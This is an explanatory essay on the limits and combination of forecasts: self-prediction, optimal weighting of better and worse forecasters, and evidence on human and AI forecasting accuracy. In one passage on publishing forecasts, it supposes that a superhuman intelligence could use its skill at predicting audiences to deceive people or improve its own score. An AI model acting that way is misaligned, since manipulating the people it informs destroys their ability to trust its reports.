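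A forecaster can also make predictions about her own future forecasts. If she now gives an event a 40% chance and expects to keep reasoning correctly, the rules of probability require that the forecasts she expects to make after tomorrow's news average 40%. She can estimate how much her forecast is likely to move, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average. If she expected it to rise, she should already have raised it.

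Popper extended his argument to societies of predictors, which can't foresee their own future knowledge either. But the argument doesn't rule out someone outside a society predicting what its members will learn. A superhuman intelligence that had already found a proof could predict what human mathematicians would find if they succeeded, and might estimate quite well when they would do so, though it could not do the same for its own next proof.

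The physicist David Wolpert proved a stricter limit, which applies to any device that is part of the world it makes predictions about. His *Physical limits of inference* (2007) covers observation and memory as well as prediction, and his *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) calls two of the results "Laplace's Demon theorems". The main idea is that a device that can answer only yes or no cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?", because answering yes makes "yes" false and answering no makes "no" false. The theorem makes no assumption about chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light, and would hold even if current physics were mistaken. It would therefore apply to Laplace's demon if the demon lived inside the universe and had to answer such questions.

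This has the same structure as the outbreak example, where announcing any forecast shifted the outcome away from it. The forecaster could avoid that problem by keeping her forecast private, but Wolpert's device can't, because the question is about the device's own answer.

Wolpert also proves that two devices can't each predict the other if either can be set to any question regardless of how the other is set. Suppose the first has to give the same answer as the second, and the second has to say whether the first will answer no. Their answers match if the first is right and differ if the second is right, so at least one must be wrong. Wolpert then defines a more powerful kind of device, comparable to a universal computer, and proves that no universe can contain more than one.

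These proofs concern only devices that have to be right in every possible case. One device may still predict another perfectly, as long as the other can't predict it perfectly too. Two devices may also predict each other correctly on nearly every question anyone cares about. So the theorems rule out a perfect predictor of everything, including itself, but they allow a superhuman intelligence that predicts people very well, and even people who predict it fairly well.

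### Can you forecast a choice while you are making it?

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that somebody deciding what to do can't assign probabilities to her own options. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, a superhuman intelligence could forecast nearly everybody else's choices but not the one it was currently making.

One of their arguments concerns reading a person's probabilities from the bets she would accept, much as observers read them from prediction-market prices. Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee, and coffee is worth a dollar more to her. She should be willing to pay nearly $99 for a ticket that pays $100 if she drinks tea, because she can then drink tea and collect. If the ticket pays out for coffee instead, she should be willing to pay nearly $100. As probabilities, these prices would mean a nearly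 99% chance of tea and a nearly 100% chance of coffee, which is impossible because they add up to more than 100%. The bets change what she will do, so they can't measure what she expected to do beforehand.

The second argument is that probabilities for one's own choices would be useless. Someone choosing between tea and coffee needs to know what will happen if she chooses each, and the chance of her choosing either doesn't help her decide which is better.

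Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, examines both arguments and suggests that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) also rejects the main arguments for the thesis, including those from betting and from the nature of agency, and proposes several uses for probabilities about one's own choices. The betting argument seems to prove less than intended. A thermometer may heat the water it measures, but the water already had a temperature. Likewise, the woman may have thought it 80% likely that she would choose coffee, based on her other mornings, even if nobody could find this out by offering her a bet.

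Levi defended the thesis against its critics in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price think that the thesis has a valid core, but that some of the disagreement comes from using words such as "credence" in different senses. The thesis is not a theorem. The betting argument for it works only if having a probability means being disposed to bet in a certain way, which the critics deny.

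No one disputes that deciding to do something is different from predicting that you will do it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines a volunteer with a brain chip that lets scientists control her thoughts. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She now predicts that she will go for a walk, but she hasn't decided to. A decision would also give her a view of her future, but she would base it on her reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely.

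Predicting one's later choices is much less controversial, and often useful. A man who knows he will eat a whole packet of biscuits if he opens it may decide not to buy one. A superhuman intelligence with long plans would also have to predict its own later choices, and might find that difficult if it expected to learn a lot before making them.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that other people would not always correctly predict a free agent's choice while she is making it, even if they knew everything about her and she never chose at random. The claim is easiest to accept if she hears the prediction before choosing and wants to prove it wrong, as in the outbreak example. If she never hears it, and her situation fully determines her choice, it is hard to see why a sufficiently well-informed predictor would fail.

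### When to publish, withhold or reword a forecast

An agent deciding what to announce has to predict what would follow from each possible announcement. It doesn't need to predict which one it will choose, so the dispute about deliberation doesn't affect this decision. Its best choice depends on what it wants, as the table shows for the bank run and the outbreak.

| What the agent wants | Bank run | Outbreak |
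|---|---|---|
| The best expected Brier score | Announce 99% | Announce 50%, and expect a score of 0.25 |
| As few disasters as possible | Announce anything under 50% | Announce 50% or more |
| To announce only correct probabilities | Announce 5% or 99% | Announce no single number |
| Correct probabilities and few disasters | Announce 5% | Give separate forecasts with and without precautions |

An agent that cared about the outcome would therefore sometimes accept a bad score. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster looks wrong afterwards and would count as an error in a tournament. If the agent also cared about honesty, it would often do best to reword the warning as a conditional forecast, as long as it could rely on people to respond sensibly.

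A forecast that merely sounds reassuring can also be worth publishing. Suppose rumours would give the bank a 20% chance of a run if the forecaster stayed silent, but announcing 5% would lower the chance to 5%. Her announcement would then be correct. If the chance would be 5% even without an announcement, she gains nothing by speaking, and a small chance of being misheard might be reason enough not to.

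An agent that wants to profit from a forecast will usually keep it secret, at least until it has traded, because publishing it would move the price. But silence can reveal information. If a forecaster is known to reassure depositors whenever a bank is safe, they will panic when she says nothing. To withhold a forecast without causing alarm, she has to stay silent about some safe banks as well.

People's reaction to a forecast also depends on what they have learned about the forecaster. If a forecaster keeps announcing a 50% chance of an outbreak to make the authorities take precautions, the authorities may eventually notice that only 20% of these outbreaks happen, and stop taking precautions at 50%. So an agent that expects to make many announcements has a practical reason to be honest, even if it doesn't value honesty for its own sake. This reason is weaker if the agent makes only one important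 announcement, or if announcing a false forecast makes it come true.

A superhuman intelligence would probably be better than people at predicting how an audience will react, and so better at steering it. It might also have many more announcements to choose from, since it could vary the wording, timing and audience as well as the number it forecasts. Whether it would use this ability to help people, deceive them or improve its own score depends on its goals, which its forecasting skill doesn't determine.

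## How much weight a better forecaster should give a worse one

A better forecaster should give weight to a worse forecast only if it carries information that the better forecaster lacks. Suppose a superhuman intelligence gives an event a 30% chance and then hears that a well-informed but usually less accurate person gives it 60%. If the intelligence already has all the person's evidence and has used it perfectly, the person's forecast adds no information about the event. But if the person has noticed something important that the intelligence missed, the person's forecast can improve the intelligence's own, even though the person's record is much worse.

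### The best weight on the worse forecast

In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to weight two forecasts of the same quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. Suppose neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. Let *σ*₁ be the better forecaster's typical error, *σ*₂ the worse one's, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. If the worse forecast gets a weight of *w* and the better one gets the rest, the expected squared error of the combination is

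(1 − *w*)²*σ*₁² + *w*²*σ*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρσ*₁*σ*₂.

The value of *w* that makes this as small as possible is

*w* = (*σ*₁² − *ρσ*₁*σ*₂) / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂).

The table shows what happens when the worse forecaster's typical error is 2 and the better one's is 1.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the worse forecast | Typical error with the best weight | Typical error of a simple average |
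|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.89 | 1.43 |

The term *ρσ*₁*σ*₂ measures the error that the two forecasters share, for example because neither could have foreseen a sudden storm. Combining their forecasts can cancel only the errors that each makes separately, so the best weight on the worse forecast is the better forecaster's separate squared error divided by the total for both. When the correlation is 0.3, the separate squared errors are 0.4 and 3.4, so the weight is 0.4/3.8, or about 0.11. A superhuman intelligence that had removed nearly all of its own separate error would therefore give other forecasts almost no weight, however much chance remained in the events.

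When the correlation is 0.5, the worse forecaster's error contains all of the better forecaster's error plus some of his own. His forecast is like a copy of hers with a random number added, so she should ignore it.

When the correlation between their errors is 0.8, he tends to make the same mistakes as her, but larger. Suppose both read thermometers that stand in the sun, and she corrects for most of the sun's effect while he corrects for very little of it. She says 20 degrees and he says 23. The gap suggests that the sun was strong, so her own figure is probably too high. Giving his forecast a weight of −1/3 makes the combined forecast 19 degrees. His forecast is as useful to her as it would be if their errors were unrelated, because it suggests which way she is wrong.

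A simple average does worse than the better forecaster alone in every row of the table, so it is a bad way to combine a superhuman intelligence's forecasts with a person's. Averaging works well in a crowd of similar people because the formula gives two equally accurate forecasters a weight of one half each.

The same idea works for probabilities. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the best weight under the Brier score. If *g* is the forecast someone already has, *f* is a second forecast and *y* is the outcome, the best weight on *f* is

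E[(*f* − *g*)(*y* − *g*)] / E[(*f* − *g*)²].

A better forecaster should give a worse one positive weight if events tend to happen more often than the better one predicts when the worse one's forecast is higher, and less often when it is lower. Suppose one forecaster says 50% for every event. Another says 70% for half of the events, which happen 55% of the time, and 30% for the rest, which happen 45% of the time. The second forecaster is badly overconfident, so his Brier score is 0.27, worse than the first one's 0.25. But he can tell which events are more likely, and the first forecaster can't, so he still deserves a weight of a quarter. That turns the forecasts into 55% and 45% and improves the score to 0.2475.

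In practice, the weights have to come from past results, so the formula is only as reliable as that record. A negative weight is especially risky if it is based on only a few cases, because the two forecasters may stop making the same mistakes.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of expert in *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004). A "database-expert" deserves trust because she has more information than we do, and an "analyst-expert" because she is better at judging what the information implies. A superhuman intelligence would be an analyst-expert on nearly everything, but people could still be database-experts on their own lives, workplaces and streets.

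Suppose a superhuman intelligence is forecasting whether a wedding will take place next Saturday. It might start at 97%, because couples rarely cancel so late. If it then learns that the bride puts the chance at 50%, it should lower its estimate. She may be a poor forecaster in general, but she knows things about the couple that it doesn't, such as how their argument last night ended.

The intelligence can treat her forecast as evidence, like a reading from an instrument, instead of adopting it or averaging it with its own. Suppose that, among couples who look the same to the intelligence, brides give a forecast this low before 40% of the weddings that are cancelled and only 0.5% of those that go ahead. Her forecast is then 80 times as likely before a cancelled wedding as before one that goes ahead. This lowers the chance that her wedding will go ahead from 97% to about 29%, which is below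 her own estimate. She may be more hopeful than her evidence justifies, and the intelligence can allow for that.

A bride who is asked how likely her marriage is to last 30 years may say 100%. If nearly every bride says this, her answer tells a superhuman intelligence almost nothing, even though she knows far more about the couple than it does. The intelligence would learn more by asking her how the couple handle money or how often they fight. Someone who knows a subject well can therefore be a useful source of facts even when her forecasts are useless.

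People can't always say what they have noticed, so asking them for facts sometimes fails. A nurse may feel that a patient is getting worse without being able to say why. Her forecast may then be the only way to use what she has noticed. A superhuman intelligence with its own cameras and sensors would need such help less often, but it would still depend on people for anything it couldn't observe.

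### What would make two forecasters agree?

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann considered two reasoners who had the same probabilities before seeing any evidence and who both revise them by the rules of probability. He proved that if their current forecasts are common knowledge, the forecasts must be equal, even if the two haven't shown each other their evidence. "Common knowledge" means that each knows both forecasts, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

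Suppose two forecasters each toss a fair coin, see only their own, and forecast whether both coins came up heads. A forecaster who sees heads says 50%, and one who sees tails says 0%. If both say 50%, each can infer that the other saw heads, so both move to 100%. If one says 50% and the other says 0%, the first moves to 0%. This holds even if the first is a superhuman intelligence and the second is a child, as long as the child has looked at the coin properly.

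This also shows a weakness of weighted averages. When both forecasters say 50%, every weighted average of their forecasts is 50%, but the right answer is 100%. Bates and Granger's formula finds the best weighted average, but another way of combining the two forecasts can be better.

Aumann's conditions would be hard to meet between a superhuman intelligence and a person. People don't follow the rules of probability perfectly, and the intelligence would know this. If a man says 0%, it would have to consider whether he misread his coin or misunderstood the question. The two may also have started with different beliefs, and either may have a reason to lie. So continued disagreement would not prove that the intelligence was unreasonable.

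The theorem does suggest how a person should respond if he tells the intelligence his forecast and everything he knows, and it still disagrees. If he believes that it is honest and a much better reasoner, he should usually adopt its forecast. That forecast would already take account of his, so averaging the two would count his opinion twice.

### Estimates that nobody can predictably correct

Yudkowsky calls an agent "epistemically efficient" relative to us if we can't predict the direction of its errors, which means we have nothing to add to its forecasts. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on the AI explainer website Arbital, gives the example of a superintelligence estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. We can't expect it to know the exact number, but we also shouldn't expect it to overestimate by 10%, because it could find any reason we had for correcting the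 estimate and apply the correction first.

The closest thing in human experience is the price of heavily traded shares. These prices are often wrong and sometimes fall sharply, but someone who claims to predict 10% changes in large American companies' share prices, month after month, is almost certainly mistaken. Arbital suggests being at least as suspicious of someone who claims to out-forecast an efficient agent as of an uncle who boasts about his profits on General Motors.

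Efficiency corresponds to a weight of zero on our forecast in Bates and Granger's formula. If the gap between our forecast and the agent's can't be used to predict the agent's error, the agent can't improve its forecast by moving it towards ours or away from it.

A commenter on the Arbital entry offers a short proof that any superintelligence must be efficient at everything. A superintelligence would correct any bias it knew about, and would be better than people at predicting its own errors. So if people could predict one of its errors, it would already have predicted and corrected that error.

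The second step is too strong. A forecaster can generally be better than us at predicting its own errors and still miss one that we can see. For example, the bride can predict that a forecast of 97% is too high because of something only she and the groom know. Arbital argues that a superintelligence could use any thought process we could, which is plausible, but it might not have access to people's observations. A superhuman intelligence is therefore more likely to be efficient about the orbit of a comet than about next Saturday's wedding.

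Efficiency is also a demanding standard. Another commenter points out that an AI could be enormously valuable or dangerous without being better than people in every way. A superhuman intelligence could still make a few systematic errors that human forecasts would help it correct.

### Testing whether human judgment adds anything

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a way to test whether people have information that an algorithm lacks. The analyst groups cases that the algorithm can't tell apart, then checks whether human judgments predict outcomes within each group. If they do, the people are adding information, even if the algorithm is more accurate overall.

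In practice, no two chest X-rays are identical, so the groups can't consist of identical cases. The test instead uses a chosen set of predictive models. Cases belong together if no model in the set can predict which of them will turn out differently from the rest, apart from a small permitted error. If *Y* is the outcome and *H* is the human judgment, using *H* within a group reduces the expected squared error by at least

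4 × Cov(*Y*, *H*)²,

again apart from the permitted error. The covariance, Cov(*Y*, *H*), is zero if human judgments don't tend to rise or fall with the outcome. The method can also use written comments, such as a doctor's notes, once another model has turned them into probabilities.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition. One task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Three radiologists and the algorithms were about equally accurate overall. For 148 patients, all eight algorithms gave a positive result. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had atelectasis and 42 did not.

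| | Patients with the condition correctly identified (of 106) | Patients without it correctly cleared (of 42) | Total correct (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The radiologists could partly tell apart patients who all looked ill to the algorithms. They also missed some patients who had the condition, so replacing the algorithms with radiologists would hardly have changed the number of correct answers, and would have reduced it in one case. Their judgments are more useful as evidence to combine with the algorithms' answers. From the algorithms' answers alone, everybody in this group has a 72% probability of having the condition. That rises to 79% if radiologist 1 also says the patient has it, and falls to 49% if she says the patient doesn't. Adjusting the probabilities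 this way would improve the Brier score on these patients from about 0.203 to 0.187.

Radiologists also added something on two of the four other conditions, fluid around the lungs and consolidation, in which the lung's air spaces fill up. The results looked similar for an enlarged heart and for fluid within the lungs, but there were too few cases to be sure.

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they weren't database-experts here. They may have noticed something in the images that the eight algorithms missed, and a better algorithm might notice it too. The three radiologists may also have been partly predicting how their colleagues would read an image, rather than whether the lung had collapsed, because the "correct" answers were the majority votes of five other radiologists and not the results of a more reliable test.

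Alur, Raghavan and Shah also used photographs of groups who had tried to escape from a room by solving puzzles, and people guessed from each photograph whether the group had succeeded. The best set of human judges was right 67.3% of the time. An algorithm using 33 features of the photographs, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time. Human guesses still predicted the outcome within every set of photographs for which the algorithm made similar forecasts. People could see the whole photograph, so they may have used details that the 33 features left out.

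A superhuman intelligence could run the same test on itself. It could collect the events it had given about a 40% chance and check whether those that people considered likely had happened more often than the rest. If they hadn't, it could stop consulting those people on that kind of question. The test wouldn't detect all useful human knowledge, because people might know something important about one rare event and nothing useful about hundreds of ordinary ones.

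### How AI forecasters use human market prices

Many of today's AI forecasters already rely on human judgments. The benchmark ForecastBench gives many of the systems it tests the human market price before they answer a market question. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.133 on 76 market forecasts without the price and 0.107 with it (Karger and colleagues). The price alone scored 0.096, according to *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), so the model would have done better to copy it.

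Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, found the same pattern in August 2026 with far more questions. The analysis uses ForecastBench's Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Higher is better, and always saying 50% scores 50.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
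| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price they saw, copied exactly | 70.93 |

Dominus calculated these figures from the benchmark's public data and code. They aren't in the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement, so they don't have the Institute's authority. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The price improved the models' scores in 29 of 30 test runs, and the 2024 results show the same effect with an older model.

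With the best weights, a combination of two forecasts should do at least as well on average as the better one, because the other can be given zero weight. The AI models did worse than the price, so they must have moved away from it too often or too far. They had some reason to move, since the price was ten days old by the deadline. The superforecasters saw the same old prices and scored 4.67 points higher than copying them would have, and Cassi AI's system scored 5.67 points higher.

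Of the 531 sets of forecasts that Dominus checked, 77 had a correlation of more than 0.95 with the market price. Those forecasters may not have copied the price, since two good forecasters with the same news should often agree. But the correlation makes a high score on market questions hard to interpret. A system that seems to match people may owe much of its accuracy to the people who set the price, and it would lose that help on a question nobody was betting on.

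### What happens when people and AI systems are combined

Several studies have compared the better forecast, the worse forecast and a combination of the two. The first three rows of the table use Brier scores, where lower is better. The last row uses the correlation between predicted and actual rankings, where higher is better.

| Test | Better forecast | Worse forecast | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
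| AIA Forecaster on ForecastBench market questions | AI: 0.085 | Market price: 0.096 | 0.075 |
| AIA Forecaster on heavily traded markets | Market price: 0.111 | AI: 0.126 | 0.106 |
| Simple language models on questions from nine sources | Existing forecasts: 0.0757 | Best AI model: 0.0946 | 0.0732 |
| Ranking of new ventures | Best AI model: 0.74 | Best human: 0.45 | 0.67 |

The AIA Forecaster belongs to the investment firm Bridgewater, whose researchers reported the results. On ForecastBench, it was more accurate than the market, yet giving it the market price still improved its Brier score by 12%. This is the most direct evidence in the table that a better AI forecaster can gain from a worse human forecast. But it comes from only 76 questions, and the system had market prices only when the researchers provided them.

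Alur, Stadie and colleagues then averaged the market price with the forecasts that scored 0.075, and the average scored slightly worse, at 0.079. They concluded that the price added nothing to their system's forecasts on these questions. That conclusion seems too strong, because the system had already seen the price when it made the forecasts, so averaging the price in again probably added little new information.

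On heavily traded markets, the market was the better forecaster, and the best combination gave the AI system a weight of about a third. The test covered 1,610 forecasts on 322 markets. Bates and Granger's formula implies that the errors of the market and the AI system were correlated at about 0.8. The AI system's weight is positive, unlike the weight in the earlier example with a correlation that high, because the two forecasters were almost equally accurate. The weight becomes negative only if the correlation is above *σ*₁/*σ*₂, which is about 0.94 here. A high correlation is normal for yes-or-no questions because neither forecaster can foresee the chance part of the outcome.

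Tiwari and colleagues also tested AI as the weaker partner, giving four language models 4,974 questions and no search tool. The existing forecasts came from prediction markets, groups of human forecasters and statistical formulas. The best model's error score was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, but adding AI forecasts to the existing ones reduced the error by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The method learned a separate set of weights for each source from questions already answered. When a source had few such questions, the method relied more on the results from all the sources together.

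The models got less weight when more people had taken part. Their weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest traders or forecasters for their source, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If a market is at 70% and the models are at 55%, those weights give combined forecasts of about 67% and 69.6%, before a final correction for calibration. On Polymarket the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero, so its prices were close to efficient relative to these models. Stronger models with access to the news might have found more to correct.

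Tiwari and colleagues also found that showing a language model the existing forecast before it answered roughly halved what the model could add. The same may be true of people, so a superhuman intelligence that wanted to learn from human forecasters should probably ask for their forecasts before announcing its own. If they heard its forecast first, many would move towards it, and the intelligence would learn less about what they knew. The gain from combining forecasts is not fully established. A later test on 1,173 new questions found an improvement of about the same size, but its confidence interval included zero.

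People were the weaker forecasters in the venture tournament, as they would be beside a superhuman intelligence. For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and AI models to compare 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, before anyone knew how much each would raise. The best AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best of three investors. Combining their rankings did worse than using the model alone. Adding the second-best AI model to Gemini raised the correlation with the actual order from 0.74 to 0.77, but the gain could easily be due to chance.

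Csaszar and colleagues combined the rankings with simple methods, such as adding up points, that didn't give the more accurate forecaster extra weight for its record. As the first table showed, a simple average of a good forecaster and a much worse one is usually less accurate than the good one alone. So the result shows that equal weights were a mistake, but the investor may still have known something useful. Better weights would probably not have helped much, though. If the combined ranking was close to a simple average, the published correlations imply that the best weight on the investor was between 0% and 8%, and that using it would have left the score at about 0.74. This estimate is very rough because there were only 30 projects.

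Weather forecasting has a much longer record of experts correcting computer forecasts. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) examined two decades of American rain forecasts. For heavy rain one day ahead, human forecasters who could see the models' output did 20% to 40% better than two leading American models, and 5% to 15% better than the main European one. Their corrections to temperature forecasts generally helped most when they changed the model's figure by eight degrees Fahrenheit or more.

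The forecasters did not beat the best statistical guidance, which combined many model runs and corrected their usual errors. A better method could therefore also supply much of what people added to the raw models. The study predates today's AI weather models, so people may contribute less to routine forecasts now. A forecaster who sees that a gauge has frozen, or that a river is already over its banks, can still add information that the model lacks.

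## What human forecasts would look like to a much smarter mind

A superhuman intelligence could give a human forecast no weight and still consider it good, because the quality of a forecast depends on how well the forecaster used what she knew.

Suppose a ferry is late on 30% of days like today, and a woman waiting for it gives it a 30% chance of being late. The harbourmaster has just heard over the radio that the ferry's engine has failed. He knows it will be late, so her forecast is useless to him, but she hasn't made a mistake. He could fairly criticise her if she had walked past a notice about the engine, or if she said 30% on every such day and the ferry was late on half of them.

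A fair test would compare her forecast with the best one anyone on the quay could have made. Comparing it with the harbourmaster's would mostly measure how much a radio helps.

This standard is hard to apply to very rare events. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that nobody can know whether the risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 25 years was 28%, so the fact that none happened is only weak evidence that the risk was tiny. A superhuman intelligence could learn more from the records of crises and false alarms, but it couldn't rerun those years to see how often nuclear war broke out.

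### How well experts have forecast politics

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over almost 20 years. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions, according to a summary by Tetlock and Dan Gardner in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between, and the experts divided ten points among the three.

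The experts did slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did much better than the experts, and students at Berkeley did much worse.

The economist Bryan Caplan has defended the experts on the grounds that the questions were hard and the possible answers narrow. Nobody could gain credit, for example, for knowing that the economy would not grow by a million per cent. This is a good reason not to conclude that experts know nothing, but it doesn't explain why the simple rule beat them on the same questions. Tetlock and colleagues also complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did.

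Some of the errors were predictable, so a much smarter mind could correct for them. Tetlock called experts who relied on one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many smaller ones "foxes", and the foxes forecast better. When events surprised them, both groups tended to change their probabilities too little. Foxes made about 59% of the change that the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs made only 19%.

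The foxes, however, were more prone than other experts to overestimate the probabilities of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some of the experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the same outcomes into detailed scenarios and asked about those. The probabilities of the scenarios should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 158%, and the foxes' was 209%, apparently because each story seemed plausible once they had imagined it.

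Accuracy also fell as the experts looked further ahead, but the 2005 results mainly covered the next one to five years. Most older forecasts about the more distant future are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. One exception is a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual number was about 6.1 billion. That error is small, but population changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

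### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few people for much longer forecasts, which he and his colleagues could score in 2022. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 20 countries, or any terrorist group, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some forecasters were specialists in the subject, and the rest were highly educated generalists. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better.

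| Subject and period | Always saying 0% | Always giving the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

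Both groups beat both baselines at 10 and 25 years, even though the base rates came from the actual outcomes and nobody could have known them beforehand. The specialists were clearly better than the generalists on nuclear weapons, but no better on borders. The specialists' 25-year nuclear forecasts averaged 72% for the countries that went nuclear and 9% for those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists.

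The scores get worse with time partly because change becomes more common, which makes the questions harder. A better measure is how much the forecasters reduced the base rate's error. On nuclear weapons, the specialists cut that error by about two thirds at 10 years and half at 25. On borders, both groups cut it by about a third at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth at 25.

This is good evidence that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but it comes from only three countries going nuclear (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Pakistan accounts for five of the ten cases in which a country went nuclear within a forecast period, because Tetlock asked about it in both years and over several periods. The statistical tests treated these as separate cases, so they make the specialists' advantage look more certain than it is. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to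 give forecasters a chance, and they don't claim that the result would hold for politics in general.

The forecasters also worked under poor conditions. They spent about a minute on each country and had to choose between 0% and 10% for anything unlikely. Yet one of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. A superhuman intelligence might well have made a better forecast from the same newspapers, but it would have no reason to call this one foolish.

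It could also find some mistakes without waiting for any outcome. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year and the years are independent, the risk over a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Someone who gives an event a 1% chance of happening in each year and also a 1% chance of happening within the century has contradicted herself, whether or not the event happens. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years usually raised their forecasts too little for longer periods. The nuclear specialists made this mistake least.

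In 1997 the specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and 40% within a hundred. A constant risk of 5% per decade would also give 40%. The generalists gave 13% and 42%, but a constant 13% per decade would give 75%. Part of the gap between 42% and 75% may come from averaging people who disagreed. If half of the generalists had said 0% for the decade and half 26%, and each assumed a constant risk, their average for the century would have been only 48%.

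### Why forecasters missed AI progress

A smarter mind might find the errors that forecasters have in common more striking than their average accuracy. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would score on three tests. Across these four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%.

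If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would give all four about a 1 in 32,000 chance of happening together. But faster progress in AI makes all of them more likely, so the four misses may amount to little more than one. The more charitable explanation is that a good forecaster should expect to be badly wrong on some subject, and here that subject happened to be AI.

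This explanation has a limit, because however closely the four results are linked, all four together can't be more likely than the least likely one alone. The superforecasters' estimates therefore implied at most a 2.3% chance of all four happening. That is low but not absurdly so, since events with that chance should happen about once in 43 tries, and anyone looking back will pick out the subject with the most embarrassing misses.

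The other explanation is that the usual method fails for AI. Good forecasters tend to start from a base rate and adjust it slightly for present circumstances. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer asks how likely AI is to help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, one of which has already been solved. A base rate from that record would be a sensible start if future solvers resembled past ones, but AI is a new kind of solver and is improving quickly. Someone who reasoned from the steady gains from larger models and more computing power might have done better, although relying on one big idea like this usually makes forecasts worse.

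Forecasters seem to have kept erring in the same direction even after seeing the early results. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The post counts this as another failure, which assumes that the claimed solution holds up. The post also mentions an attempt to fix the problem by telling an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly. According to the Institute's experts, the system then raised its answers to every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

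Forecasters who took part in a survey about AI in 2025 are a counterexample. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they were about right on benchmark scores, though they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. So people who already expected fast progress avoided the mistake, at least for one year ahead. This somewhat supports the idea that the usual method was at fault, but the same people would have been wrong if progress had stalled.

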